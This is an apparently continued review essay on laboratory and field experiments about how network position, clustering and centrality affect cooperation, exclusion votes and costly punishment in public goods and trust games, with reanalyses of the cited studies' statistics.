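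Theory gives a reason to expect clustering to make no difference in this game. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* notes that when people play in pairs and all have the same degree, the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for cooperation depends only on network size and degree. Clustering matters in group games where a player's earnings also depend on people two steps away. Suri and Watts called theirs a public goods game, but a player's earnings depended only on direct neighbours, each of whom passed on 0.4 per point, so it works like a set of two-person games. Even in group games, the benefit of clustering may be limited. Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, find that clustering notably helps when a player's neighbours compete to pass on their choice, but not when the player compares earnings with one randomly chosen neighbour.

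The condition that Rand and colleagues tested also predicts a decline in every layout. They give a ratio of 2.67 for this game, but that is the figure for four neighbours. With five, the cost is 0.12 per neighbour and the ratio is 3.33, which is still too low to meet the condition. Rand and colleagues add that players could not see their neighbours' earnings, and so could not copy the most successful one.

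### Neighbours played by a computer

The null result could mean that people do not respond to their neighbours at all, or that they respond but clustering has no additional effect. To find out which, Suri and Watts ran 30 games in which a computer played four of the 24 positions. It contributed all 10 points every round in 13 games and nothing in the other 17. The researchers did not tell players that some neighbours might be computers. They placed the computers so that each of the 20 people had exactly one as a neighbour, except in the random network, where this was only approximately possible.

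People contributed more than those in the ordinary games when they played with cooperating computer players, and less when they played with defecting ones. This happened in all five layouts. People were as likely to reduce their contributions in response to a low contributor as to increase them in response to a high one.

To measure how strongly people responded to cooperators, the researchers compared the extra points that the four computer players gave, beyond the average for people in those positions, with the extra points that the 20 people gave as a result. For each extra point from the computer players, the people together added 1.04 points in the cliques, 1.09 in the paired cliques, 1.38 in the cycle, 0.80 in the small world and 1.00 in the random network. There were five people for every computer player, so when each computer player gave one extra point, each person gave roughly 0.2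 more on average. The response did not grow with clustering. In the cliques, where a computer player's neighbours were all linked to each other, it was almost the same as in the random network, which had less than a tenth as many triangles.

### How a real response disappears from the average

Clustering did make people's contributions more alike. Suri and Watts found that linked pairs of people made more similar contributions than unlinked pairs, and that the similarity was greater still when the two also shared a computer player as a neighbour, forming a triangle. Triangles had this effect equally around generous and selfish computer players.

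A simple rule shows why this leaves the average unchanged. Suppose each player's next contribution is

$$c_i(t+1) = \alpha + \beta\,c_i(t) + \gamma\,\bar{c}_i(t),$$

where $\bar{c}_i(t)$ is the average contribution of player i's neighbours. To get the average of the whole network, add this up over all players and divide by their number. If everyone has five neighbours, each player's contribution appears in exactly five neighbours' averages, with a weight of one fifth each time. The network average $m$ therefore follows

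$$m(t+1) = \alpha + (\beta + \gamma)\,m(t),$$

which contains nothing about who is linked to whom.

For example, suppose six players start by contributing 8 points each and six start with 2, and everyone moves halfway towards their neighbours' average each round. If the two groups are separate cliques, nobody changes their contribution, so one group stays generous and the other selfish. If the 12 players are thoroughly mixed, they all drift towards 5. The overall average is 5 in both cases.

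The average would change if people responded more strongly in one direction. If generous players became less generous faster than selfish players became more generous, the mixed group's average would fall below 5, while the two cliques would still average 5. The reinforcement argument for clustering depends on this kind of asymmetry.

Evidence is mixed on whether cooperation and defection spread equally. In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) studied a game with only two choices. On fixed networks, having all neighbours cooperate rather than none multiplied a defector's odds of switching to cooperation by about 2.2 and divided a cooperator's odds of switching to defection by about 10. They also mention three earlier fixed-network experiments in which only defection spread, and suspect that seeing defectors earn more put those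 players off cooperating. Clustering might therefore matter more in such games than in the one Suri and Watts used, but Jordan and colleagues did not vary it.

Clustering could also help by spreading information, which the game did not allow. David-Barrett (2023), in *Clustering drives cooperation on reputation networks, all else fixed*, models ten agents with four neighbours each, who treat someone as a cheater if enough of their trusted neighbours do. Neighbours can warn each other about a shared contact only if they are linked, so higher clustering exposes cheaters sooner. Suri and Watts's players could not exchange messages. (Language-model agents in *NetworkGames* (2025) cooperated most on regular, highly clustered networks.)

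### Whether cooperation spreads further than one step

The layouts also differed in how far apart players were, which would matter if cooperation spread along chains of links. The first series with computer players could not test this well because almost everyone was directly exposed to one. Suri and Watts therefore ran 20 more games in which four cooperating computer players sat in two linked pairs. Some people had two of them as neighbours, while others could be affected only through another person. The researchers left out the layout of separate cliques because it cannot produce this arrangement.

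People two steps from the cooperating computer players contributed slightly less than people in the same positions in games without computer players. Later games without computer players showed no general decline in contributions that could explain this. Surprisingly, people with two cooperating computer players as neighbours gave less than people with only one, though still more than people with none. Suri and Watts infer that too much generosity invites others to take advantage of it. This result also counts against clustering, because it means cooperators do more good when spread out than when concentrated.

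Finding no effect at two steps is only weak evidence that there is none. If a computer player gives 5 points more than a person would, and each neighbour gives 0.2 points more for every extra point, those neighbours give 1 point more. Someone two steps away who is connected to two of them might then give 0.4 points more. An effect of that size would be easy to miss in 20 games.

Fowler and Christakis (2009) had reported in *Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks* that cooperation spreads to three degrees of separation. They reanalysed a public goods experiment by Fehr and Gächter in which 240 people played six rounds in groups of four, with groups changed every round so that nobody met the same person twice. If F and E were in a group in round 1, and E and A were in a group in round 2, F was two degrees from A in round 3. A never saw what F did, so any influence F had on A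 must have passed through E.

| Extra contribution per extra point given by someone at this distance | One degree | Two degrees | Three degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without punishment | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| With costly punishment | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The effect at three degrees of separation is significant only in the version with punishment. The effect at one degree, about 0.2, is close to the effect of the computer players in Suri and Watts's games. Fowler and Christakis also found that low contributions influence others as strongly as high ones.

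The two designs measure distance differently. In Suri and Watts's networks, a person two steps away stays two steps away for the whole game. Suri and Watts object that in the reshuffled groups the same individual appears once per round, so distance partly measures how someone's present behaviour depends on their own past. A person who gave more after meeting a generous player, and kept doing so, would carry the effect into every later group, even without influence travelling along the links of a fixed network.

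Influence passing from person to person also does not easily explain the size of the three-degree effect. If each link passes on 0.18 of a change, three links pass on 0.18³, or about 0.006, a tenth of the estimated 0.06. Differences between sessions might account for some of the rest. The main estimates control for the round and for a person's own earlier contribution, but not for the session, so people in a generous session could seem to influence one another at a distance.

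Bond (2019), in *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks*, repeated the analysis on another experiment with reshuffled groups. Without punishment, the effect stopped at one degree. It reached three degrees only where punishment was cheap for the punisher and costly for the target. The only evidence of an effect beyond one degree without punishment is therefore one small effect that Bond did not reproduce.

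### What clustering predicts about one person

Everyone in the four cliques had a clustering coefficient of 1, while players in the random network averaged 0.09, yet the two groups contributed similar amounts. All players had the same degree, and none chose their place in the network. Local clustering therefore helps little in predicting how much a person will contribute, but it does help predict how closely their contributions will match their neighbours'.

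Within one network, the effect of clustering is harder to separate from that of betweenness. In the paired cliques, the players who exchanged a neighbour have clustering 0.6 and the others have 0.9. But the first group also has a raw betweenness of 12.5, compared with 0.5 for the others, because every path between the two cliques runs through them. Suri and Watts compared individual contributions across layouts, not between these two kinds of player. Even if the players with lower clustering had given less, their position between the cliques could have been the reason.

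## A player who holds two pairs together: contributions and exclusion votes

Unlike Suri and Watts, Van Leeuwen and colleagues compared players who connect two parts of a group with the players they connect. They made one player in a group of five the only connection between two pairs, and let the group vote on who could stay.

### What it costs to exclude the centre

The 250 participants, all students at the University of Amsterdam, played the public goods game with an endowment of 50 points and a return of 0.6 per point. Each session had five blocks of five rounds, with new groups of five for each block. A random draw assigned each participant to position C (the centre), N, W, S or E, which they kept for the whole session. After each round, all five group members saw what each position had contributed.

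The experiment had three versions. In one, with 85 participants, nobody could leave the group. In another, with 75, everyone was linked to everyone else, and after each of the first four rounds players could vote to exclude any member. Votes were free and anonymous. A player voted against by at least half the group (three votes in a group of five) sat out the rest of the block and earned 50 points a round. The last version, with 90 participants, had the same voting rule, but C was the only link between N and W on one side and S and E on the other.

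Contributions also reach players who are only indirectly linked, so C's position doesn't affect anyone's earnings while C stays in the group. It matters only because of what happens if the group excludes C, which is why there was no version with a bridging player and no votes. If four players contribute everything and one contributes nothing, each of the four earns the following per round.

| | Everyone linked | C links two pairs |
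|---|---|---|
| The group keeps the free rider | 120 | 120 |
| The group excludes the free rider, who is N, W, S or E | 120 | 120 |
| The group excludes the free rider, who is C | 120 | 60 |

Excluding a free rider normally costs the others nothing, but excluding C when C connects the two pairs halves their earnings, because each pair loses the other's contributions.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues predicted the effect of this using a model with two kinds of player. Cooperative players always contribute everything and vote against anyone who does not. Self-interested players care only about their own points. Let p be the share of cooperative players. In the fully linked network, a self-interested player who contributes everything in the second-to-last round earns 150 and then expects 50 + 120p in the last round. One who contributes nothing earns 170 but is excluded by the group and gets 50 in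 the last round. Contributing is at least as good if p is at least 1/6.

Exclusion is less of a threat to a bridging C, because self-interested players would lose the other pair's contributions and so never vote against C. C is excluded only if at least three of the four others are cooperative. Even if 40% of people are cooperative, that happens only 18% of the time, and a self-interested C does best to contribute nothing from the start. The model therefore predicts that a bridging C contributes less than the other players in the group, and less than a C whom the others don't need.

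### The contributions

These are the average contributions over all rounds, out of 50 points. The p-values compare C with the other players in the same version, using six independent sets of 10 or 15 participants. The researchers reshuffled the groups within each set.

| Version | C | N, W, S and E | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No votes, everyone linked | 26.7 | 25.9 | 0.678 |
| Votes, everyone linked | 34.6 | 35.0 | 0.473 |
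| Votes, C links two pairs | 34.7 | 38.6 | 0.003 |

The bridging players gave 10% less than the others in their groups. The researchers describe this as players taking advantage of a central position.

However, players in the same role without the bridging position gave 34.6, almost the same as the bridging players (p = 0.968). The gap arose because the other players gave 38.6 when C had the bridging position and 35.0 when C did not, and that difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.183). The pattern was the same in the first round of each block, before any votes in that block. C averaged 40.2 without the bridging position and 39.0 with it, while the others averaged 39.1 and 43.9 respectively.

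The experiment therefore gives evidence that a bridging position opens a gap between C and the rest, but no direct evidence that people contribute less when they become a bridge, which is the most natural meaning of the claim that central players free ride because they are central. *Authority and Centrality*, a working paper on the same experiment (van Leeuwen, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2015), reports that the gap was significantly larger with the bridging position than without it (p = 0.016).

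The gap has two possible explanations. C's position may have made the others more generous without changing C's own behaviour. Or the people in the bridging version may have happened to be more cooperative, in which case C would have given about 38 points without the position and held back because of it. The second explanation fits the researchers' claim, and if it is right, comparing the two versions would hide the effect. The model gives it some support, since N, W, S and E have the same risk of exclusion in both networks and so have no reason in the model to give more.

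C's averages had standard deviations of 6.8 and 4.5 points across the independent sets, so the difference between the two versions has a standard error of about 3.3 points. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a true fall of four points, which is the size of the whole gap.

Few bridging players were free riders. In the first four rounds, they gave 39.2 points on average and the others gave 43.8, and most of this gap comes from players who gave slightly less than everything. About 35% of the bridging players' contributions were between 40 and 44 points, compared with 17% of the others'. Another 41% were between 45 and 50, compared with 66%, and only 6% were 5 points or less, compared with 2%.

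### The votes

In both versions with votes, groups excluded fewer than 20% of players by the end of a block, and C was no more likely to be excluded than anyone else. To compare how voters treated central and peripheral players who contributed the same amount, van Leeuwen and colleagues estimated the chance that one player votes against another. Contributing more made a vote against a player much less likely everywhere. In the fully linked network, C's role made no difference. In the bridging network, the estimated chance that each other member voted against a player who contributed nothing was 73% if that player was in the periphery (N, W, S or E), but only 46% if the player was in the centre.

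The group needs three votes to exclude someone, and in practice these come from the other four, because players almost never voted against themselves. If each of the four votes against the player independently with probability v, the chance of at least three votes is

$$4v^3(1 - v) + v^4 .$$

The first term covers the four ways in which exactly three of the four can vote against the player, and the second covers all four voting against. For v = 0.73 this is 0.42 + 0.28 = 0.70. For v = 0.46 it is 0.21 + 0.04, or about 0.26 when v is not rounded. A complete free rider faces a 70% chance of exclusion in the periphery and a 26% chance in the centre. Under the majority rule, a difference of 27 percentage points in single votes becomes a difference of 44 points in exclusions.

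Votes are probably not independent, though, since all four voters have just seen the same contributions. If the voters always agreed, the chances of exclusion would be the same as the chances of a single vote to exclude, 73% and 46%. The true difference is probably between 27 and 44 points. The estimates for complete free riders also rest on few cases. The 18 bridging players made at most 360 choices in rounds followed by a vote, and 6% of those is only about 20.

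The leniency towards the centre shrinks as contributions rise. The researchers' coefficients imply that, in a full group halfway through a block, each other member votes against a player who gives 25 points about 19% of the time if that player is in the periphery and 12% if in the centre. At 40 points, both figures are about 3%. So voters treated central players like anyone else at the amounts they usually gave. A periphery player could also have given 39 points instead of 44 with little risk. Voters were more lenient towards central players mostly at low contributions, which few of those players made. Their leniency therefore does not explain why C gave less than the others, unless players in that role expected to need it.

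### Earnings

Bridging players earned 124.0 points a round and the other members of their groups earned 119.6, a difference of 3.7% (p = 0.001). Everyone in an intact group receives the same amount from the fund, so the bridging players' lead comes mostly from the points they kept. The other members did not earn less than players in groups without a bridging player, who earned 113.5 in the periphery of the fully linked network (p = 0.361). Average earnings for all players, including excluded players, were 102.1 without votes, 113.6 with votes and 120.5 with votes and a bridging player. The last two do not differ significantly (p = 0.308).

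Van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open whether bridging players could have taken more, but their figures allow a rough estimate. A centre who gave nothing in the first round, instead of 39.2 points, would have gained 0.4 × 39.2, or about 16 points. An excluded centre would have lost about 89 points in each of the next three rounds, because a centre in an average group earned about 139 and an excluded player gets 50. With a 26% risk of exclusion, the expected loss is about 70 points, so giving nothing at the start would have left the centre worse off on average.

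A player who cut their contribution to 25 points would have gained about 6 points a round. If the others voted independently, the risk of exclusion would have been under 1%, and the expected loss in the first round less than 2 points. If they always voted together, the risk would have been 12% and the loss about 32 points. A moderate cut like this would have been profitable only if voters rarely agreed. This calculation does not account for conditional cooperators, who might have reduced their own contributions in response.

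### A centre who also divides the fund

The 2015 working paper contains three more versions of the experiment, with another 225 participants, in which C also divided the money. The experimenter tripled the contributions of a full group, C chose how much of the total to keep, and the other four shared the rest equally. Van Leeuwen and colleagues call this power over the money *authority*, to distinguish it from the power of a bridging position.

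In this game, C's contribution is no longer a sign of generosity, because C gets back three points for every point contributed. Nearly all players in this role contributed everything. The researchers therefore measured C's cooperativeness as the share of the endowment C contributed, multiplied by the ratio of the amount C passed on to the amount the others would have received from an equal split. This measure is 1 for a centre who contributes everything and splits the fund equally, and 0 for one who keeps it all. For the other players, cooperativeness is the share of the endowment they contributed.

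| Version with authority | Cooperativeness of C | Cooperativeness of the others | Share of centres excluded by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No votes, everyone linked | 0.46 | 0.38 | – |
| Votes, everyone linked | 0.50 | 0.69 | over 90% |
| Votes, C links two pairs | 0.65 | 0.68 | about 50% |

Groups removed centres with authority quickly. In the fully linked network, more than 40% were gone after one round, although in the first few rounds they were about as cooperative as everyone else. Voters targeted them even when they split the fund equally. By contrast, groups excluded fewer than 20% of the other players in every version. (The cooperativeness of centres in the fully linked network comes increasingly from a few survivors, so the later rounds are hard to interpret.)

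The votes partly follow the incentives. Without the bridging position, a group that excludes C can carry on as four people with an ordinary fund that nobody controls, whereas with it, excluding C leaves two separate pairs. The bridging position did protect C, as exclusions fell from over 90% to about 50%. But about half of the groups still gave up the other pair's contributions to remove the person who controlled the money.

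Bridging players with authority were about as cooperative as the rest of their group (p = 0.753), unlike in the main experiment. They still earned far more, 163.4 points a round compared with 95.4 for the others, because they kept the largest share of the fund. Players earned 109.0 points on average, compared with 120.5 when the bridging player had no authority. The working paper uses the anthropological term "tolerated theft" for the leniency towards bridging players without authority. The term does not apply to those with authority, whose groups often excluded them for much less.

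### A centre whom nobody can exclude

If the centre's advantage comes from the threat of a broken network, it should disappear in a game without exclusion. Van Leeuwen and colleagues could not test this, because the bridging position in their game would have no effect without exclusion. Caria and Fafchamps (2017), in *Expectations, Network Centrality, and Public Good Contributions*, used a different game in which a central player has more influence even though the links are permanent. Their participants, male farmers in villages in Maharashtra, India, played in groups of eight on a star network, with one centre linked to seven others.

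Each farmer received three notes of 50 rupees and decided how many to contribute. Depending on the session, each note paid 60% or 80% of its value to the contributor and to each direct neighbour. At 80%, a note from the centre costs that player 10 rupees and gives 40 to each of the seven others, 280 in total. A note from anyone else also costs 10 rupees but gives 40 to the centre only. A person who cares about the group's total, or about equal earnings, should therefore give more when in the centre.

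Before learning which of the two positions they would hold, all the farmers stated what they would give in each. For the centre, they stated an amount for each possible average contribution by the seven others. Because the same people made choices for both positions, different kinds of people holding the positions cannot explain a difference in giving between them.

On average, farmers in the centre gave as much as the others. They were conditional cooperators who matched the group instead of using their greater influence. Groups achieved only about half of the possible gains from cooperation, and would have achieved 82% if the central player had always given everything. When the experimenters announced how much the group expected the central player to give, the share of central players who gave exactly that amount rose by 11.5 percentage points. Average contributions rose by 13% in groups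 whose members had weak ties outside the experiment, but did not rise in other groups.

Here the central player has seven neighbours and a betweenness of 21, since every pair of the others connects only through the centre. This player does not give less than the rest. That agrees with the Amsterdam comparison, in which C gave the same amount with or without the bridging position. It also fits the idea that a central player holds back only when the others would lose too much by excluding them. The games, participants and payoffs differ too much to choose between these interpretations.

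### Which property of the position matters

Comparing C with the other players in the bridging network cannot separate the effects of the three measures, but comparing C across the two networks does slightly better. C has four neighbours in both, but in the bridging network C's betweenness rises from 0 to 4 and clustering falls from 1 to 1/3. The other players' betweenness and clustering stay the same, while their degree falls from 4 to 2. The null result for C therefore applies to betweenness and clustering together, with C's own degree fixed.

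C has an advantage, however, because the group would split without C, and none of the three measures captures this exactly. In a ring of five, each player has a betweenness of 1, but the other four remain connected if any one player leaves, so betweenness would predict leniency that the incentives do not support. The network of nine described earlier would separate the number of neighbours from the ability to split the group, because in it a player with only two neighbours connects two groups of four.

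The participants also knew their positions. In all three versions, the screen showed a "Center" in the middle of a diagram. The label alone had no detectable effect, since C did not behave differently from the others where the position had no consequences. But the instructions for the bridging version also showed that excluding C would leave two separate pairs. If nobody knows that someone connects two groups of colleagues, that person cannot exploit the position in this way, and the colleagues cannot make allowances for it.

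Finally, the experiment assigned the central position at random. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that if the central player had earned the position, both that player and the others might find free riding more acceptable. They also suggest that people who hold a group together may instead feel responsible for it and contribute more. Each could be true of different people, and outside the laboratory people do not become bridges at random. Renzini and Squazzoni (2024), in *Network Footprints*, cite earlier research in which people in bridging positions tended to be more individualistic and more inclined to adapt their behaviour to their audience.

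Their own experiment, with 252 students in Milan, was about how information spreads, not a social dilemma. Students who had acted as bridges in their own social lives were better at choosing the person from whom news would spread fastest through a network. If experience as a bridge changes how people act in networks, an experiment that puts newcomers in the centre for an hour will miss that part of the effect. A survey of people who are already bridges would include it, but could not separate it from the traits that made them bridges.

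## Punishment by central players: four-person networks and village third parties

The voters in Amsterdam could exclude a player at no cost to themselves, whereas costly punishment requires the punisher to pay and leaves the target in the group. If players can punish only their neighbours, a player's position in the network determines whom they can punish, how many others could punish the same target instead, and who can retaliate.

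### Six positions in groups of four

Fatas, Meléndez-Jiménez and Solaz (2018), in *The Vertical Cooperative*, studied punishment in four-person networks with 144 students in Valencia. They randomly assigned each student a position in a group of four, which stayed together for 40 rounds. In each round, every player received 50 points, and each point contributed returned 0.5 points to each of the four members, linked or not. Players saw only their neighbours' contributions. They could not punish in the first 20 rounds. The experimenters then announced 20 unexpected further rounds, with a punishment stage after the contributions.

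A player could give each neighbour up to ten penalty points, and each point cut the neighbour's earnings for that round by 10%. One penalty point cost the punisher 2 points, two cost 4, five cost 18 and ten cost 60. If three players contributed everything and the fourth contributed nothing, the fourth earned 125 instead of the 100 that a full contribution would have brought. Two penalty points removed this advantage by taking away 25, and cost the punisher only 4. Players learned how many penalty points they had received but not from whom, although a player with one neighbour could work it out.

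The four networks contain six kinds of position.

| Position | Players | Degree | Local clustering | Betweenness (raw) | Betweenness (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network, everyone | 36 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle, everyone | 36 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Line, inner player | 20 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Line, end player | 20 | 1 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Star, centre | 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
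| Star, periphery | 24 | 1 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

The centre of a star and a member of the complete network both have three neighbours, so their own degree cannot explain a difference in their behaviour, but clustering or betweenness could. An inner player in the line and a player in the circle differ only in betweenness. An end player in the line and a peripheral player in the star have the same values on all three measures.

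### Contributions and earnings

The table gives averages per round. The last three columns refer to the 20 rounds with punishment.

| Position | Contribution before punishment | Contribution with punishment | Penalty points sent | Penalty points per neighbour | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 23.6 | 38.5 | 1.27 | 0.42 | 73.65 |
| Circle | 18.9 | 25.6 | 1.25 | 0.62 | 62.04 |
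| Line, inner | 15.6 | 27.3 | 1.52 | 0.76 | 55.76 |
| Line, end | 16.5 | 24.6 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 67.06 |
| Star, centre | 25.4 | 38.4 | 1.77 | 0.59 | 67.06 |
| Star, periphery | 23.4 | 35.0 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 79.74 |

Members of the star contributed 35.9 points on average, compared with 26.0 on the line, which also has three links, and 38.5 in the complete network, which has six. Fatas and colleagues conclude that the star does better than the other incomplete networks and as well as the complete one, but the evidence for this is weaker than these averages suggest. Their regression, which accounts for the limits of 0 and 50 on contributions, puts the star 10.9 points above the line and 9.1 below the complete network, with standard errors of nearly 6 points on both estimates. Only the gap to the line is significant at the 10% level, but the two gaps are almost the same size.

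Much of the star's lead in contributions also existed before anyone could punish. In the first 20 rounds, its members gave 7.8 points more than players on the line. With punishment the gap was 9.9 points, only about 2 more. The star's lead over the circle doubled, from 5 points to about 10. The star's advantage is clearer in earnings. Once punishment became possible, average earnings rose by 2.7 points in the star but fell by 4.6 on the line and 6.9 in the circle.

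Star centres did not share in that gain. They earned 67.06 points a round, while peripheral players earned 79.74. The centres' higher contributions account for only 3.4 points of this gap, and the rest comes from punishment. Without punishment, the same contributions would have earned a centre about 83 points, so punishment reduced each centre's earnings by about 16 points a round and each peripheral player's by about 7. Most of the centre's loss came from receiving punishment. The three peripheral players together sent the centre about 1.2 penalty points a round, which would take about 10 of the 16 points. Fatas and colleagues instead attribute the centres' low earnings to the cost of disciplining others.

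### Whether star centres strike back

Fatas and colleagues attribute the star's success to how its centres punish. In their account, the centres punish low contributors, leave high contributors alone and do not retaliate when punished. Punishing people who gave more than oneself is called antisocial punishment. The table shows the researchers' estimates of how many more penalty points a player gives a neighbour for each point by which the neighbour gave less than the punisher, for each point by which the neighbour gave more, and for each penalty point the punisher received in the previous round. Standard errors are in brackets.

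| Position | Neighbour gave less | Neighbour gave more (antisocial) | Penalties received last round (retaliation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 0.190 (0.011) | −0.021 (0.017) | 0.166 (0.038) |
| Circle | 0.167 (0.012) | 0.040 (0.013) | 0.271 (0.053) |
| Line, inner | 0.151 (0.011) | −0.002 (0.015) | 0.149 (0.055) |
| Line, end | 0.160 (0.019) | 0.076 (0.016) | 0.181 (0.109) |
| Star, centre | 0.186 (0.015) | 0.002 (0.028) | 0.010 (0.092) |
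| Star, periphery | 0.149 (0.020) | 0.027 (0.019) | 0.258 (0.118) |

Players in every position punished low contributors, and star centres did so almost exactly as members of the complete network did. Star centres showed no antisocial punishment, but this was not unique to them. Only players in the circle and at the ends of the line clearly punished people who had given more. Fatas and colleagues write that the inner players on the line also punished antisocially, but the coefficient for those players is −0.002.

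That leaves retaliation, where the star centre's coefficient of 0.010 does stand out, but it is also the least precise estimate for any player with more than one neighbour. The 32 people in the star treatment formed eight groups, so all 456 observations of centres come from eight people. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.19, which includes the complete network's coefficient of 0.166. The difference between the two coefficients is 0.156 (standard error about 0.10, p about 0.12). The regression allows for lasting differences between individuals but not between groups, so these standard errors are probably too small. The data are compatible with centres never retaliating and with centres retaliating as much as players in the complete network.

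In *Social hierarchies*, Fatas, Melendez-Jimenez and Solaz (2019) also claim that star centres raise their contributions after peripheral players punish them, and they repeat this in the abstract of the 2020 journal version. Their own estimates do not support it. A star centre's contribution changed by −0.1 points for each penalty point received (standard error 0.7). Peripheral players in the star gave 1.8 points more for each penalty point (standard error 0.65). End players on the line gave 0.5 points more (standard error 0.63), and the difference between the estimates for peripheral and end players could be due to chance. Peripheral players in the star also retaliated when punished, and their retaliation coefficient is significant and larger than the centre's.

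The periphery's response could still explain why punishment works better in a star. A first penalty point costs the centre 2 points. If the target then gives 1.8 points more, the centre gets back 0.9 in each round the increase lasts, so it recovers the 2 points by the third round.

The centre is also the only player the others see, so conditional cooperators on the periphery all follow the same example. This helps cooperation if the centre adjusts upwards more readily than downwards. For each point of difference between their own contribution and the others' average, star centres raised their contribution by 0.61 points when they were below the average and lowered it by 0.47 when they were above it. Members of the complete network raised theirs by 0.66 and lowered theirs by 0.83. The standard errors for the centres are 0.22 and 0.15, so the difference between their upward and downward adjustments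 may be due to chance.

### Positions that the three measures cannot tell apart

End players on the line sent almost three times as many penalty points as peripheral players in the star and contributed about 10 points less, although both have the same degree, clustering and betweenness. The difference in punishment remains significant after controlling for how much the neighbour gave. Unless the groups happened to differ, something other than these measures of a player's own position must also matter.

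One candidate is the neighbour's position. A peripheral player in the star can leave punishing the centre to the two other peripheral players, whereas only one other person can punish an end player's neighbour on the line. Measures that count longer walks through the network do capture this difference. A peripheral player in the star can take three two-step walks (back to themselves or on to either of the other two), and an end player on the line can take two.

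Inner players on the line have the same degree and clustering as players in the circle but four times the betweenness, and the two groups behaved similarly. Inner players gave 27.3 points, compared with 25.6 in the circle, and sent slightly more penalty points, though the difference in punishment was not significant in the regression. They were less inclined to punish high contributors, by about two standard errors, which is the opposite of what Fatas and colleagues say about the line.

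Star centres sent 39% more penalty points than members of the complete network, but the difference is not significant once the regression accounts for contributions. If the difference is real, the likely reason is that only the centre of a star can punish a peripheral free rider.

### Groups that change every round

Carpenter, Kariv and Schotter (2010) found clearer evidence that star centres punish more in *Network Architecture and Mutual Monitoring in Public Goods Experiments*. They recruited 264 students in New York and Berkeley, who played 15 rounds, again in groups of four. Players kept their network position, but a computer formed new groups every round. Each player had 25 tokens, and every token a player contributed returned 0.4 to everyone in the group. Players could spend half a token to take one from a neighbour.

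Star centres and members of the complete network gave almost the same amount. The chance that someone punished a complete free rider was also similar, at 47% in the star and 48% in the complete network. But when centres punished, they took about 3.4 tokens more from the target (p = 0.05). Centres also earned about 4 tokens less per round (p = 0.01). Carpenter and colleagues suggest that people who share a target hold back because they cannot tell how much the others will take, while a centre knows that no one else will punish the target.

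Here the star did not raise contributions above those in the circle. Its members gave 51% of their tokens, compared with 55% in the circle and 56% in the complete network, and the differences are not significant after controlling for individual differences. Fatas and colleagues think the contrast arises because their groups were fixed. The centre of a fixed group benefits when punishment makes a peripheral player more generous, whereas in a group that lasts one round, most of the benefit goes to whoever meets that player next. Fixed groups also allow retaliation against the person who caused the harm, which is nearly impossible when partners change. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two experiments also differ in payoffs and the students in Valencia had already played 20 rounds together.

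Carpenter and colleagues also tried a star with one-way links. As in the ordinary star, the centre could watch and punish the other three players, but they could not watch or punish the centre. Contributions fell to 33%. In the regression, these centres contributed almost 10 tokens less than centres in the ordinary star.

Another experiment, with 84 fixed groups of four in Britain and the United States, separated the power to punish from information by showing everyone all contributions. In some groups, one member could neither punish nor be punished. That member gave 3.85 of 10 tokens on average, while the other three gave 5.89, close to the 6.50 in groups where everyone could punish everyone. Players tended to punish those who had punished them in the previous round, whether or not those punishers had contributed little. Players could see who had punished them, so this experiment measured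 revenge more directly than the Valencia study could.

### Who occupies the centre

Eckel, Fatas and Wilson (2010), in *Cooperation and Status in Organizations*, used only the star network and gave the central position to the person with either the highest or the lowest score on a trivia quiz. The other members followed the central player's example more closely when that player had the highest score, and punishment had the least effect in those groups.

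According to *Leadership success linked to social status* (Martinez, 2011), the 80 participants in Valencia played in groups of four and knew how the researchers had chosen the centre. They played 20 rounds without punishment, then 20 in which the centre and the other players could punish each other. Low-scoring centres punished much more often, and contributions in their groups rose substantially. But the other players retaliated, and these centres earned considerably less than anyone else.

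Position was the same in both versions, so it cannot explain the difference. But with 80 people there were only ten centres of each kind, and the quiz affected how the others saw the centre as well as selecting people with more or less general knowledge, who may also punish differently. Eckel concluded that a group should not choose its leader arbitrarily, but Fatas and colleagues chose their centres at random and their groups still cooperated well.

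McMurray (2022), in *Oxytocin Spreads Cooperation in Social Networks*, reports a later experiment in which researchers gave the central players, or hubs, a nasal spray containing either oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, or a placebo. In a prisoner's dilemma with punishment, played by 204 people, hubs given oxytocin were more likely to cooperate and to punish defectors, and cooperation in their networks increased. Oxytocin also made hubs more trusting in a separate trust game, but this did not explain the spread of cooperation. The results support the idea that punishment by a hub influences the rest of the network. They do not show that hubs punish more than other people, or that giving the spray to people with few neighbours would have had less effect, because only hubs received it.

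### Third parties in 40 Indian villages

The networks in all these experiments existed only in the laboratory. Breza, Chandrasekhar and Larreguy (2015), in *Network Centrality and Informal Institutions*, asked whether a person's place in a real village network makes them a more effective enforcer. In 2010 they recruited 24 people in each of 40 villages in Karnataka, India.

The participants played an investment game face to face. A sender and a receiver each started with 60 rupees. The sender chose how much to pass on, the experimenter tripled it, and the receiver chose how much to return. If the sender passed on everything, the two had 240 rupees in total instead of 120, but the sender gained only if the receiver returned more than 60. In some games a third villager watched, and in others the third villager could also fine the receiver, paying 1 rupee for every 4 that the receiver lost.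 The researchers drew the three roles at random, and no two people played together more than once.

They measured position by eigenvector centrality, which gives people a high score if their neighbours have high scores. The score $e_i$ of person i satisfies

$$\lambda e_i = \sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j ,$$

where N(i) is the set of i's neighbours and λ is the one value that allows every score in a connected network to be positive. In the five-player network from Amsterdam, C's score is 1.56 times that of each other player, although C has twice as many neighbours and is the only one with any betweenness.

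Breza and colleagues justify the measure with a model in which news passes along each link with a fixed probability, and they count how often it reaches other people. When news can travel for a long time, this count ranks people by eigenvector centrality. (Strictly, that requires a high enough probability. Otherwise the ranking is the one given by Bonacich centrality.)

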